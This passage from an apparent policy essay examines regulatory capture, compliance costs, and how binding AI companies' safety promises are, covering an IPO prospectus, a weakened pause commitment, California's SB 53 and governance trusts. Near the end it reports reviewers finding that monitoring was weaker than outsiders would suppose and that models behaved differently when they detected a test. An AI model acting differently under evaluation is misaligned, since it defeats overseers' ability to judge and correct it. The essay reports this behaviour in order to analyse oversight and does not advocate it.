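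Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018), in *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?*, reached the opposite conclusion from similar data. They found no significant relationship between regulation and the rate at which businesses opened or created jobs. New businesses fell from 13.7% of American businesses in 1980 to 11.7% just before the 2008 recession. The decline was just as widespread in lightly regulated industries as in heavily regulated ones, where it should have been worse if federal regulation were responsible.

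Gutiérrez and Philippon explain the conflict by arguing that regulation hurts small firms but not always large ones, so an average over all firms can hide the damage. This is probably only part of the answer, because Goldschlag and Tabarrok say their result holds for different subsets of firms. The two studies also address different questions, since regulation could hurt small companies without being the main reason that Americans start fewer businesses.

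Both studies rely on RegData, a database that counts words such as "shall" and "must" in federal regulations and estimates which industries they apply to. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Does Regulation Hurt Innovation?* points out that an order to hang up a poster counts as much as an order to install billions of dollars' worth of pollution equipment. An AI law could include one "shall" about publishing a safety framework and another about waiting for permission to release a model, and RegData would count them equally, so neither study is much help in predicting the effects of a single law of that kind.

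Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Large companies might lobby in response to harmful rules they already expect. Gutiérrez and Philippon tried to rule this out by looking at lobbying that rose when incumbents had more cash to spend, and found that small firms still did worse. They concede that this test is imperfect, since other changes in an industry can also affect cash flow.

### Why mid-sized firms pay the most

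In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) classified 19,636 work tasks by whether they involved following regulations, then used a survey of about 1.2 million workplaces to estimate how much employers paid people to do the compliance tasks. By their narrowest definition, the average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance between 2002 and 2014.

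The share of wages spent on regulatory compliance was 47% higher at firms with about 500 employees than at the smallest firms, and 18% higher than at the largest. Trebbi and colleagues found two main reasons. Many rules exempt small firms, so the burden grows as a company does. Beyond a certain size, though, a company can afford specialists who handle compliance more efficiently. They found no sign that inspectors were going easier on small firms.

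A mid-sized company therefore has most of the duties of a large company but not its efficiency, which could make it harder for mid-sized firms to challenge the leaders. The difference in spending is small, though. If the smallest firms spent 1% of wages on compliance, mid-sized firms would spend 1.47% and the largest about 1.25%. A company with 500 employees and a $50 million payroll would save only about $110,000 a year by matching the largest firms' rate.

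The study leaves out some costs that could matter more, including delayed products, abandoned investments and the initial work of learning the rules. It also covers only existing companies, leaving out those that regulation kept from starting. It doesn't measure the benefits of regulation.

### AT&T and the telephone monopoly

When Theodore Vail returned as president of AT&T in 1907, the company faced thousands of competitors. Its main patents had expired in the 1890s, and independent companies operated nearly half of the country's telephones. Vail argued that telephone service worked best as one national system, and he was willing to accept government regulation in return for being allowed to run it.

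He got most of what he wanted. Congress put interstate telephone service under the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1910, and state after state gave a commission power over local service. Many of these state commissions made a new company prove that the public needed a second telephone service. In 1921 Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved them.

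AT&T's share of American telephones grew to about four fifths by the early 1930s. Regulation was not the only reason, since the company had also bought competitors and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. In 1913, under pressure from the Justice Department, it promised to connect independent telephone companies and limit its purchases of competitors.

In return, the public got a reliable network and prices controlled by commissions, and by 1970 about nine in ten households had a telephone. But the number of telephones had grown much faster under competition, from fewer than 300,000 in 1893 to about 6 million in 1907. Customers also had no clear right to attach equipment that AT&T had not supplied until 1968, and the monopoly lasted until the government broke up the company in 1984. Regulation had helped to create that monopoly, though it probably also protected people from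 some of the monopoly's abuses.

### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, sold about half of all cigarettes in the United States when it campaigned for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate tobacco. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids supported the same legislation, an alliance that closely fits Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists" theory. Rival cigarette makers called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because limits on advertising would make it harder to win customers from the leading brand.

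The bill became law in June 2009. It restricted marketing, banned most flavoured cigarettes and required the FDA's permission for new products, while cigarettes already on sale in February 2007 could stay on the market. Ten years later, Philip Morris had not gained the expected monopoly. It still had about half of the cigarette market, roughly the same share as when the law passed. In 2013, the FDA cleared the first new cigarettes under the law's main route for products similar to existing ones. They were made by Lorillard, which had opposed the law.

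The barrier to entry had more effect on e-cigarettes, which had barely existed when Philip Morris began lobbying. The FDA extended the law to them in 2016, and by the end of 2024 it had authorised only a few dozen, all from brands that big tobacco companies now owned. Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, had bought one of those brands in 2023. Even this barrier often failed, because shops sold huge numbers of unauthorised disposable e-cigarettes, mostly from China.

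The public probably benefited from the law, though it's hard to say how much. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 21% in 2009 to under 12% in 2022, but it was already falling, and higher taxes and e-cigarettes also contributed. If e-cigarettes helped people quit, keeping most e-cigarettes off the legal market may have reduced that benefit, though it may also have kept some teenagers from using nicotine.

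### Sam Bankman-Fried and crypto regulation

In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, lobbied for the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act. This Senate bill would have put trading in bitcoin and similar assets under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator. He testified before Congress and gave tens of millions of dollars to political campaigns. Some people in the industry objected that the bill would favour exchanges like his over decentralised ones, where software matches buyers with sellers and there may be no company to register. Open-weight AI developers make a similar complaint about duties that only a company in control of its model can carry out.

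FTX went bankrupt that November, and the bill died without a vote, so it gave no company an advantage and the public no protection. Days after the bankruptcy, a Vox reporter asked Bankman-Fried whether his talk of good regulation had been just PR, and he said it had. A jury later convicted him of a fraud that cost customers billions of dollars.

We rarely have such clear evidence that a request for regulation was insincere. But the bill would have made exchanges keep customers' assets separate from their own, which FTX had not done. If it had passed earlier and covered FTX's main exchange, which operated from the Bahamas, it might have protected the customers Bankman-Fried defrauded. His dishonesty isn't a good reason to reject the rule he asked for, though it is a good reason not to trust a company just because it asks for regulation.

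### Safety rules in competitive markets

Kahn argued that safety rules and competition can coexist, using San Francisco's restaurants as an example. He borrowed the comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who often says that a sandwich shop in the city has to follow more regulations than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn thought this was less true since California had passed its AI law, but still true of federal rules.

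Goldschlag and Tabarrok suggest that regulation might even help new restaurants, because people may be more willing to try an unfamiliar one if they know that health rules apply to it. The GDPR had the opposite effect on small website vendors, and the difference may be in how customers learn whom to trust. A health inspection gives a new restaurant the same proof of cleanliness as a famous one, but a small advertising vendor in 2018 had no comparable certificate, so Google was the safer choice for nervous website owners.

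Kahn also argued that regulation was not the main reason for concentration in the car industry. The history supports him. When federal safety standards for new cars began in the late 1960s, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler sold about nine in ten cars in the United States. By 2008, they sold fewer than half of new cars and light trucks. The foreign manufacturers that took their customers had to meet the same standards. But most of these manufacturers were already large companies at home, so their success doesn't show that a startup could have done the same.

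Airlines come closer to an experiment. Until 1978, the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled entry to the market, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulated safety. Congress then removed the controls on entry but kept the safety rules. Dozens of new airlines started flying, fares fell, and flying continued to get safer. Many of the new airlines failed, and the industry later consolidated, but safety certification alone had clearly not kept competitors out.

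The FAA, Amodei's template for AI regulation, also certifies aircraft designs. Boeing and Airbus make almost all large airliners. Certification is expensive, but a new manufacturer would need many billions of dollars to develop an airliner even without it. In this respect, frontier AI is more like the airliner market than the restaurant market.

### How far the comparisons apply to AI

AI also has high fixed costs, which favour large companies, and it has far fewer competitors than the markets the GDPR affected. If one of five equal companies left a market and the others divided its customers equally, the concentration index would rise from 2,000 to 2,500. The GDPR raised the index for all website vendors by 25 points.

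Exemptions based on size would prevent some of the harm seen in other industries. The GDPR applied even to a hobbyist with one app, whereas most of the AI proposals exempt small developers. Developers just above the thresholds would be in the position of the mid-sized firms that Trebbi and colleagues studied. The number of employees would be a poor measure of size, though, because an AI company with very few staff can spend a billion dollars a year.

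An exempt startup could still lose customers. A bank choosing an AI supplier might insist on a model that had passed an outside evaluation, even if the law did not require one from a small developer. The startup would avoid the cost of the evaluation but look riskier than Anthropic. Cheap voluntary testing could help by giving the startup something like a restaurant's inspection certificate.

The cost of computing had concentrated frontier AI development in a few companies before any of these laws existed. A modest compliance cost may stop someone who can develop an app for very little money, but it matters much less to a company that needs billions of dollars for computing. A law like those proposed in 2026 would therefore probably deter a smaller share of entrants than the GDPR did. If the market had only five frontier developers after a law passed, that would not be evidence of capture,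 since there were about that many before.

The telephone and e-cigarette cases suggest that critics should worry less about paperwork than about an agency's power to keep companies out of the market. None of the main AI proposals would have an agency decide, as telephone commissions did, whether the market needs another developer. But Amodei's November outline would let an agency block a training run, and a slow or understaffed agency could hold back newcomers much as the FDA's reviews did. The effect would be worse if the law exempted models already on the market. Foreign open-weight models might then get around the barrier, as disposable e-cigarettes got around the FDA's, which would weaken both the leaders' advantage and the safety case for the law.

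## Which safety promises still bind after an offering

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, so for now the public depends largely on what the companies have promised. These promises differ greatly in legal force. A false claim in a prospectus can cost a company billions of dollars, but it can drop a published safety pledge at any time. The table orders the main kinds of promise roughly by how hard they are to break without consequences.

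| Promise | Who can enforce it | How the company can get out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Factual claim in an S-1 | Investors who lost money; the SEC | It can't, once it has sold the shares |
| Safety framework that California requires | The state's attorney general | Publish a new version and give reasons |
| Duty to balance profit against a public benefit | Shareholders with enough stock | Change the charter, with votes by the board and shareholders |
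| Control of the board by a trust or foundation | The trust or foundation, by replacing directors | Amend the governing documents, with the required votes |
| Voluntary safety policy | Almost nobody | Rewrite it |

### Claims in a prospectus

Investors have three main ways to sue over a false statement. All three require the statement to be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have considered it important.

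- Section 11 of the Securities Act covers the registration statement. Investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, or even that it was careless. Directors and underwriters can escape liability by showing that they checked the facts properly, but the company cannot.
- Section 12 covers the prospectus and spoken sales pitches. People who bought in the offering can return their shares and get their money back with interest, unless the seller proves that it took reasonable care.
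- Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under a 1934 law, also covers essays, interviews and anything else that could mislead investors. But they have to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the falsehood caused their loss.

Section 11 compensates investors when shares fall below the price they paid or the offer price, whichever is lower. Anthropic's offer price was $83. If a false safety claim came to light and the shares fell to $60, buyers of the 980 million shares in the offering could claim $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion, less any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had other causes. If the shares instead fell from $106 to $90, they could claim nothing under section 11, though someone who had paid $106 could still try to recover the loss under Rule 10b-5.

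Investors suing under section 11 must also show that their shares came from the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023). Previously restricted shares could start trading alongside the offering shares from 15 December. Once they do, people who buy on the market will find this much harder to prove.

Much of what companies say about safety is too vague to be false. Courts dismiss lawsuits over vague optimism, which lawyers call puffery, because they assume no reasonable investor relies on it. In its S-1, Anthropic describes its corporate structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility, and a judge would probably call that puffery.

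The founders' letter in the same filing is more specific. It says Anthropic held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors" (quoted in Gadinis, 2026, *Berkeley Law professor*). This is a claim about past events, so internal emails and sales forecasts could show that it was false.

A pledge about the future is harder to sue over. Gadinis mentions Anthropic's pledge to keep Claude free of advertising. If the company introduced advertisements in 2028, that alone wouldn't make the pledge a lie. Investors would have to show that Anthropic was already planning to introduce them when it made the pledge, or that the pledge was misleading because it left out facts.

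Since 1995, federal law has protected listed companies from many private lawsuits over forecasts and plans, but Congress excluded IPOs from this protection. A pledge in the S-1 therefore carries more legal risk for Anthropic than the same pledge would in its next annual report. The difference is smaller than it sounds because, under a similar doctrine created by judges, specific warnings can defeat a claim over a forecast, and Anthropic's S-1 contains many warnings.

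Safety claims sometimes lead to large payments. Massey Energy, a coal company, repeatedly assured investors that its mines were safer than the industry average. In April 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners, and the share price collapsed. A federal judge refused to dismiss the assurances as puffery, and the shareholders later settled for $265 million. The settlement covered only the fall in the share price, so the miners' families had to bring separate claims under other laws.

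People harmed by an AI model would be in the same position as those families, because securities law compensates only shareholders who lose money. Suppose a company falsely told investors that it always ran a certain safety test, and skipping the test let it release a model months early. If the model sold well and nothing went wrong, the shares would rise and no investor would have a loss to recover, however much danger the public had been in. The SEC could still seek a penalty without proving a loss, but it would focus mainly on what investors had been told, and it could not order the company to run the test.

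### A policy the company can rewrite

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, Anthropic would pause training or delay the release. Gadinis credits the policy with changing the field, because two rival companies adopted similar frameworks within months.

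In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, and it needed no outside permission to make the change. It cited competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026).

There is a serious argument for the change. If one company stops and its rivals don't, dangerous models arrive almost as soon, and the most cautious developer may no longer be at the frontier to influence how others build them. But competitive pressure was foreseeable in 2023, and a commitment to pause matters most when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without comparable ones. OpenAI added a similar clause to its own framework in April 2025.

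Anthropic's second reason, the lack of federal regulation, supports Amodei's case for a law, because a law would also bind Anthropic's competitors. But critics can fairly reply that a company that makes its restraint depend on a law has more reason to influence what the law contains, and that Anthropic's confidential draft bill would have made it hard for the government to order a pause.

The change came about two weeks after Anthropic closed its February funding round, so investors in that round invested while the pledge was in force. Even if some of them did so because of the pledge, they would have had no loss to sue over, because Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in that round to $965 billion in May.

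Anthropic has revised the policy again since then. The contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Revising a threshold doesn't necessarily weaken it, and a company that never revised its policy would soon be testing for the wrong dangers. The problem is that the same company revises the thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them.

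The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, including by breaking promises in a voluntary policy. It has done this mostly over privacy. Facebook agreed to a settlement in 2012 over broken privacy promises and paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating that settlement. But changing a policy openly, as Anthropic did, is not obviously deceptive.

### What California's law adds

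SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. It then makes breaking that framework illegal:

1. The developer writes a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, how it secures its models and when it uses outside evaluators.
2. It publishes the framework and has to comply with it.
3. It reviews the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and explain why.
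4. If it breaks the framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about complying with it, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

Nobody else can sue a developer for breaking its framework, but employees can sue if it punishes them for reporting certain dangers or violations. This protection is important because employees are the most likely to know about a breach.

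SB 53 requires a developer to keep its current promise and explain a new one, but the new one can be weaker. The law would therefore not have prevented the February change. Anthropic had argued that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning transparency, and it was right on that narrower point, because the law makes it harder to change a framework quietly.

Anthropic also divided its promises between two documents. It wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go further than the law. A company has good reason to do this, since it might otherwise promise less for fear of being sued. But readers have to check which document a promise is in to know whether the state can enforce it.

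The legal framework also applies only to "frontier models" trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less. So Anthropic could probably violate its framework in handling one of those models without breaking the law.

Whether a safety framework binds a company can depend on its wording. In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required. OpenAI had classed the coding model as a high cybersecurity risk. It replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods. If ambiguity works as a defence, companies have a reason to write their frameworks vaguely, much as they do with a prospectus,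 where vague claims can be excused as puffery.

The maximum penalty is small for the largest developers. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A court finding that Anthropic had broken its own safety framework would hurt the company far more than the penalty, because banks and other cautious customers pay it partly for being trustworthy.

### Who can enforce a public benefit

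Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. According to Anthropic's S-1, its public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Gadinis cites a July 2026 decision by Delaware's Court of Chancery, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, that shows the difference this makes. The court held that directors of ordinary corporations must focus solely on making shareholders richer, while directors of public benefit corporations must balance shareholders' interests with those of others. So Anthropic's board could delay a profitable model for safety reasons without having to claim that the delay would make up for the lost profit.

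But the duty to balance these interests doesn't require directors to put safety first. A director satisfies it by making an informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve. Anthropic's board could release the same model early, record that it had considered the danger, and usually defend the decision successfully in court.

Only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a private company, the minimum is 2% of the shares, which would have cost about $19 billion at Anthropic's May valuation. In a listed company, it is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Anthropic's IPO therefore reduced the minimum to about 24,000 shares at the offer price. Shareholders can pool their holdings to reach it, so a hundred safety campaigners with $20,000 of stock each could bring a case.

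In this respect, going public made a safety promise easier to enforce. Shareholders who sued to enforce it would still probably lose, because directors have so much discretion, and a shareholder who thought Anthropic was neglecting profits could sue under the same rule. A person who owned no shares could not sue under it, even if a Claude model had injured them.

A company can also give up its public benefit status. Under Delaware law this usually takes a proposal from the board and a majority of the shareholders' votes, though a charter can require more. At Anthropic, the proposal and the vote both depend on two unusual shares of stock.

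### The Trust and the founders' vote

The Long-Term Benefit Trust owns the only share of Anthropic's Class T stock. It can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors, but the share has no claim on profits. The Trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, and one seat is empty. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the other four:

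- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and none of these careers was mainly in AI safety. Anthropic's founders also helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said that relying on five people in this way was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

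The other unusual share, Class F, belongs to a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of the three directors the Trust doesn't choose. IPO investors split the remaining 49.9% with the other Class A holders, including the founders.

If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the Class F share follows the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the Trust would then hold the most power in the AI company.

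The Trust's power is not permanent either. Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Under the S-1, employees get a separate class of stock that votes only on certain matters, and Mowshowitz concludes from the new arrangements that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. But Stokel-Walker writes that several parties must agree before the structure can change, so the founders probably could not change it casually.

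Suppose Amodei wanted to release a model that the trustees considered dangerous. The Trust has no veto over releases. It could try to persuade its four directors to stop him, and replace them if they refused. Those directors form a majority of the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. But the trustees would need to learn of the danger in time, and Frazier had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required management to defer to the board on such a release. If the trustees did act, the founders and employees could try to change the Trust's powers.

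A board's legal powers may be of little use when staff and investors oppose its decision. OpenAI's board was entitled to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but it had to take him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors objected. Most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety, but a board acting on safety grounds would face the same pressure. Many of Anthropic's employees now hold stock that they could soon sell, which would give them another reason to oppose a halt.

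The founders' vote protects Anthropic from shareholders who would trade safety for growth, but it also protects the founders from being overruled when they change their own minds. Anthropic's leadership dropped the commitment to pause nine months before the public could buy shares, so public shareholders were not responsible for that decision.

How the founders vote may depend partly on how much money they have at stake. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offer price. Each has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave about $4 billion. They can give away shares without losing control, because the Class F vote doesn't depend on how many they own. Keeping the pledge would reduce but not eliminate their financial motive to break a promise. It would also leave them in charge of a company in which they have much less money at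 stake.

### OpenAI's Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and is still controlled by one, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns about 26% of the business, but its control comes from a separate class of stock that lets it appoint and remove the company's directors. It could therefore sell its 26% stake and remain in control.

The Foundation's safety committee has more direct power than Anthropic's Trust. Under OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can stop the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Normally, though, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough, and the committee has to intervene to stop a release.

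Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

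One clear advantage of OpenAI's arrangement for the public is that the attorney general can enforce the agreement and charity law without owning shares or losing money. No charity controls Anthropic, so no public official has the same role there. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, reported that the attorney general's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. They belong to a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, and they complain that its articles of incorporation never define the "safety and security decisions" over which the Foundation has sole authority.

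Aguilar and Bracy also warned that investors might be buying into a company whose controlling charity was legally bound to put its mission above the share price. They said OpenAI should disclose this risk. For anyone worried about safety, that legal duty is the reason to want the charity in control, and pressure to weaken its control may grow if OpenAI sells shares to the public.

### The record on earlier promises

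In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, with no penalties and no system for checking compliance. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined whether the companies had kept them. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and looked for evidence in what 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed 75.6% of the time, and resolved their disagreements with their colleagues.

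The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed a year later than most, came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, but neither showed that it had properly empowered its trust and safety team.

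These scores measure disclosure more than behaviour. A company that kept a promise without publishing evidence got a zero for it, even though there are good reasons not to describe security measures in detail. The scoring was generous in other ways. Companies got credit for a constructive step even if they also contradicted it, and several passed the test on labelling AI-generated images and sound because they made neither. Still, the high scores for OpenAI and Anthropic show that the companies asking for regulation had at least documented more of what they promised than most of the industry.

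Two later assessments were less favorable. The 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an academic project involving some of Wang's co-authors, found that the average openness score had fallen from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41, although the test had also become harder. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gave Anthropic and OpenAI the highest grade it awarded, a C+, in its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025. No company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of highly capable AI. Neither index directly measures whether companies keep their promises.

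Some promises are specific enough to check without an index. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. It disbanded the team in May 2024, and no one could sue over the promise, although *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount.

### Reports and reviews in place of a pause

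Since February, Anthropic has relied more on publishing regular risk reports and having outsiders review them. In the second report, a 186-page document from August, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low". According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company also disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its screening for chemical and biological misuse. This disclosure is some evidence that the reports are more than marketing.

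METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the chapter on misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk had probably been low in July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

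METR's agreement is therefore less reassuring than it seems. If the models were safe because their abilities were limited, that protection weakens as models improve, and Anthropic told investors that its business depends on building better ones.

The review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto it or remove any part, but removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions. In November METR published a deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time it saw far more private data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the purpose was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, but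 the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's conclusions without being able to check much of the evidence.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If a company and its reviewer disagree about a threshold in a voluntary policy, the company's view prevails. The reviewer can only disagree publicly, and only because the contract allows it. Gadinis considers monitoring to be the weakest part of Anthropic's system for a similar reason. He points out that the company warns investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test and that its monitoring doesn't cover every use.

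### "Not a safe AI company"

When nobody can enforce a promise in court, the main penalty for breaking it is a damaged reputation. Critics tried to impose that penalty on Anthropic on 18 November, the day before its shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", accusing it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about and of using safety as a brand while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation".

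The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, led the effort. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, according to the Center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) highlighted two less likely allies, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, who is better known online as Beff Jezos and wants AI development to go faster.

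The accusation about weakened pledges is correct, since Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. The word "quietly" is unfair, because the company published the new policy and the press covered it within a day or so. The signatories could hardly all mean the same thing by "self-serving regulation." Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, would presumably find Anthropic's proposals too weak, while Verdon would find them too strict. Anthropic's lobbying record supports Soares's view more than Verdon's.

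Some of those behind the statement have interests of their own. Wolf's company depends on open models, Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, has advised xAI on safety. These interests are a reason to check their claims rather than dismiss them, as with the investors who accuse Anthropic of capture.

Amodei has long answered the charge of racing with his "Race to the Top" theory. The day after the statement appeared, he gave an assurance that outside pressure would not set Anthropic's pace. A shareholder would find it very hard to sue over that assurance because it is a prediction about his own future conduct, it is too general for a court to test, and he made it after the company had set its offer price.

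## How to judge a request or a promise made before an offering

The heads of AI companies know more than Congress does about how dangerous their models are. Legislators would like to use that knowledge, but these executives could gain or lose a great deal of money from the resulting laws. Economists have worked on this problem since the 1970s, and their answers help to separate credible statements from those that any company would make.

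### What an interested party's words can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models a speaker who knows something that a listener doesn't. The speaker makes a statement about it, and the listener decides what to do. Economists call such statements cheap talk because they are free to make and nobody punishes lies. Crawford and Sobel showed that cheap talk can still convey information if the two sides want similar things, but only in broad categories.

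Suppose the danger from new AI models lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely, and Congress wants rules exactly as strict as the danger warrants. A company knows the danger, but it would always like the rules to be 0.1 stricter because strict rules hurt its rivals. If Congress believed exact figures, the company would exaggerate them. The most it can credibly convey is whether the danger is above or below a dividing line:

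*dividing line = ½ − 2 × bias*

With a bias of 0.1, the line is at 0.3. If the company reports low danger, Congress knows the level is between 0 and 0.3. If it reports high danger, Congress knows only that the level is between 0.3 and 1. With a bias of 0.25 or more, Congress learns nothing from the report.

A company's statement is more informative when it goes against the company's own interest, so how much weight an AI company's warnings deserve depends on which way the company is biased. If Anthropic mainly wants to burden its rivals, its warnings deserve much less weight. If it mainly wants to avoid delays to its own models, as its lobbying on the power to block releases suggests, its warnings are more informative because they go against that interest.

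Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) uses education to explain why actions can convey more than words. In his model, able workers produce 2 units of value and others produce 1, but employers can't tell them apart. Each unit of education costs an able worker half a unit of value and anyone else a full unit. Suppose employers pay 2 to workers with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. An able worker spends 0.75 to earn an extra 1. The same raise would cost the others 1.5, so they don't get the education. Employers can then identify able workers by their education, even if it taught them nothing.

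Education works as a signal because its cost differs between the two groups. If it cost everyone 0.75, everyone would get it, and employers would learn nothing from it. An expensive safety measure is therefore good evidence of a company's sincerity only if a company that cared solely about profit would have found it too expensive.

In his November essay, Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then take more interest in the practice. But if responsible practices attract good staff, a purely profit-seeking company would adopt them too. The public still benefits from the practices but learns less from them about the company's motives.

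### How far to change your mind

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

*new odds that a company is sincere = old odds × (chance that a sincere company would do this ÷ chance that a self-serving company would)*

In this example, a company is sincere if it would give up substantial profit for safety, and self-serving if it wouldn't. All the numbers are invented. The last two columns show how likely a reader should afterwards think it is that the company is sincere, if they started at 50% or 20%.

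| What the company does | Chance if sincere | Chance if self-serving | Reader who began at 50% | Reader who began at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls for regulation | 95% | 75% | 56% | 24% |
| Takes a costly step | 40% | 8% | 83% | 56% |
| Could take the step but doesn't | 60% | 92% | 39% | 14% |

A call for regulation barely changes either reader's opinion of the company, because most companies of both kinds would make one. Repeating the call adds even less, since a company that publishes one essay on regulation will probably publish another. Taking the costly step is much stronger evidence in the company's favor, and declining to take it counts moderately against the company.

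The 8% figure matters most. If the step also brought enough good publicity that 30% of self-serving companies would take it, the first reader would end up at 57%, almost the same as after an essay. People who disagree about Anthropic often agree on what it did but disagree on how many profit-seeking companies would have done the same.

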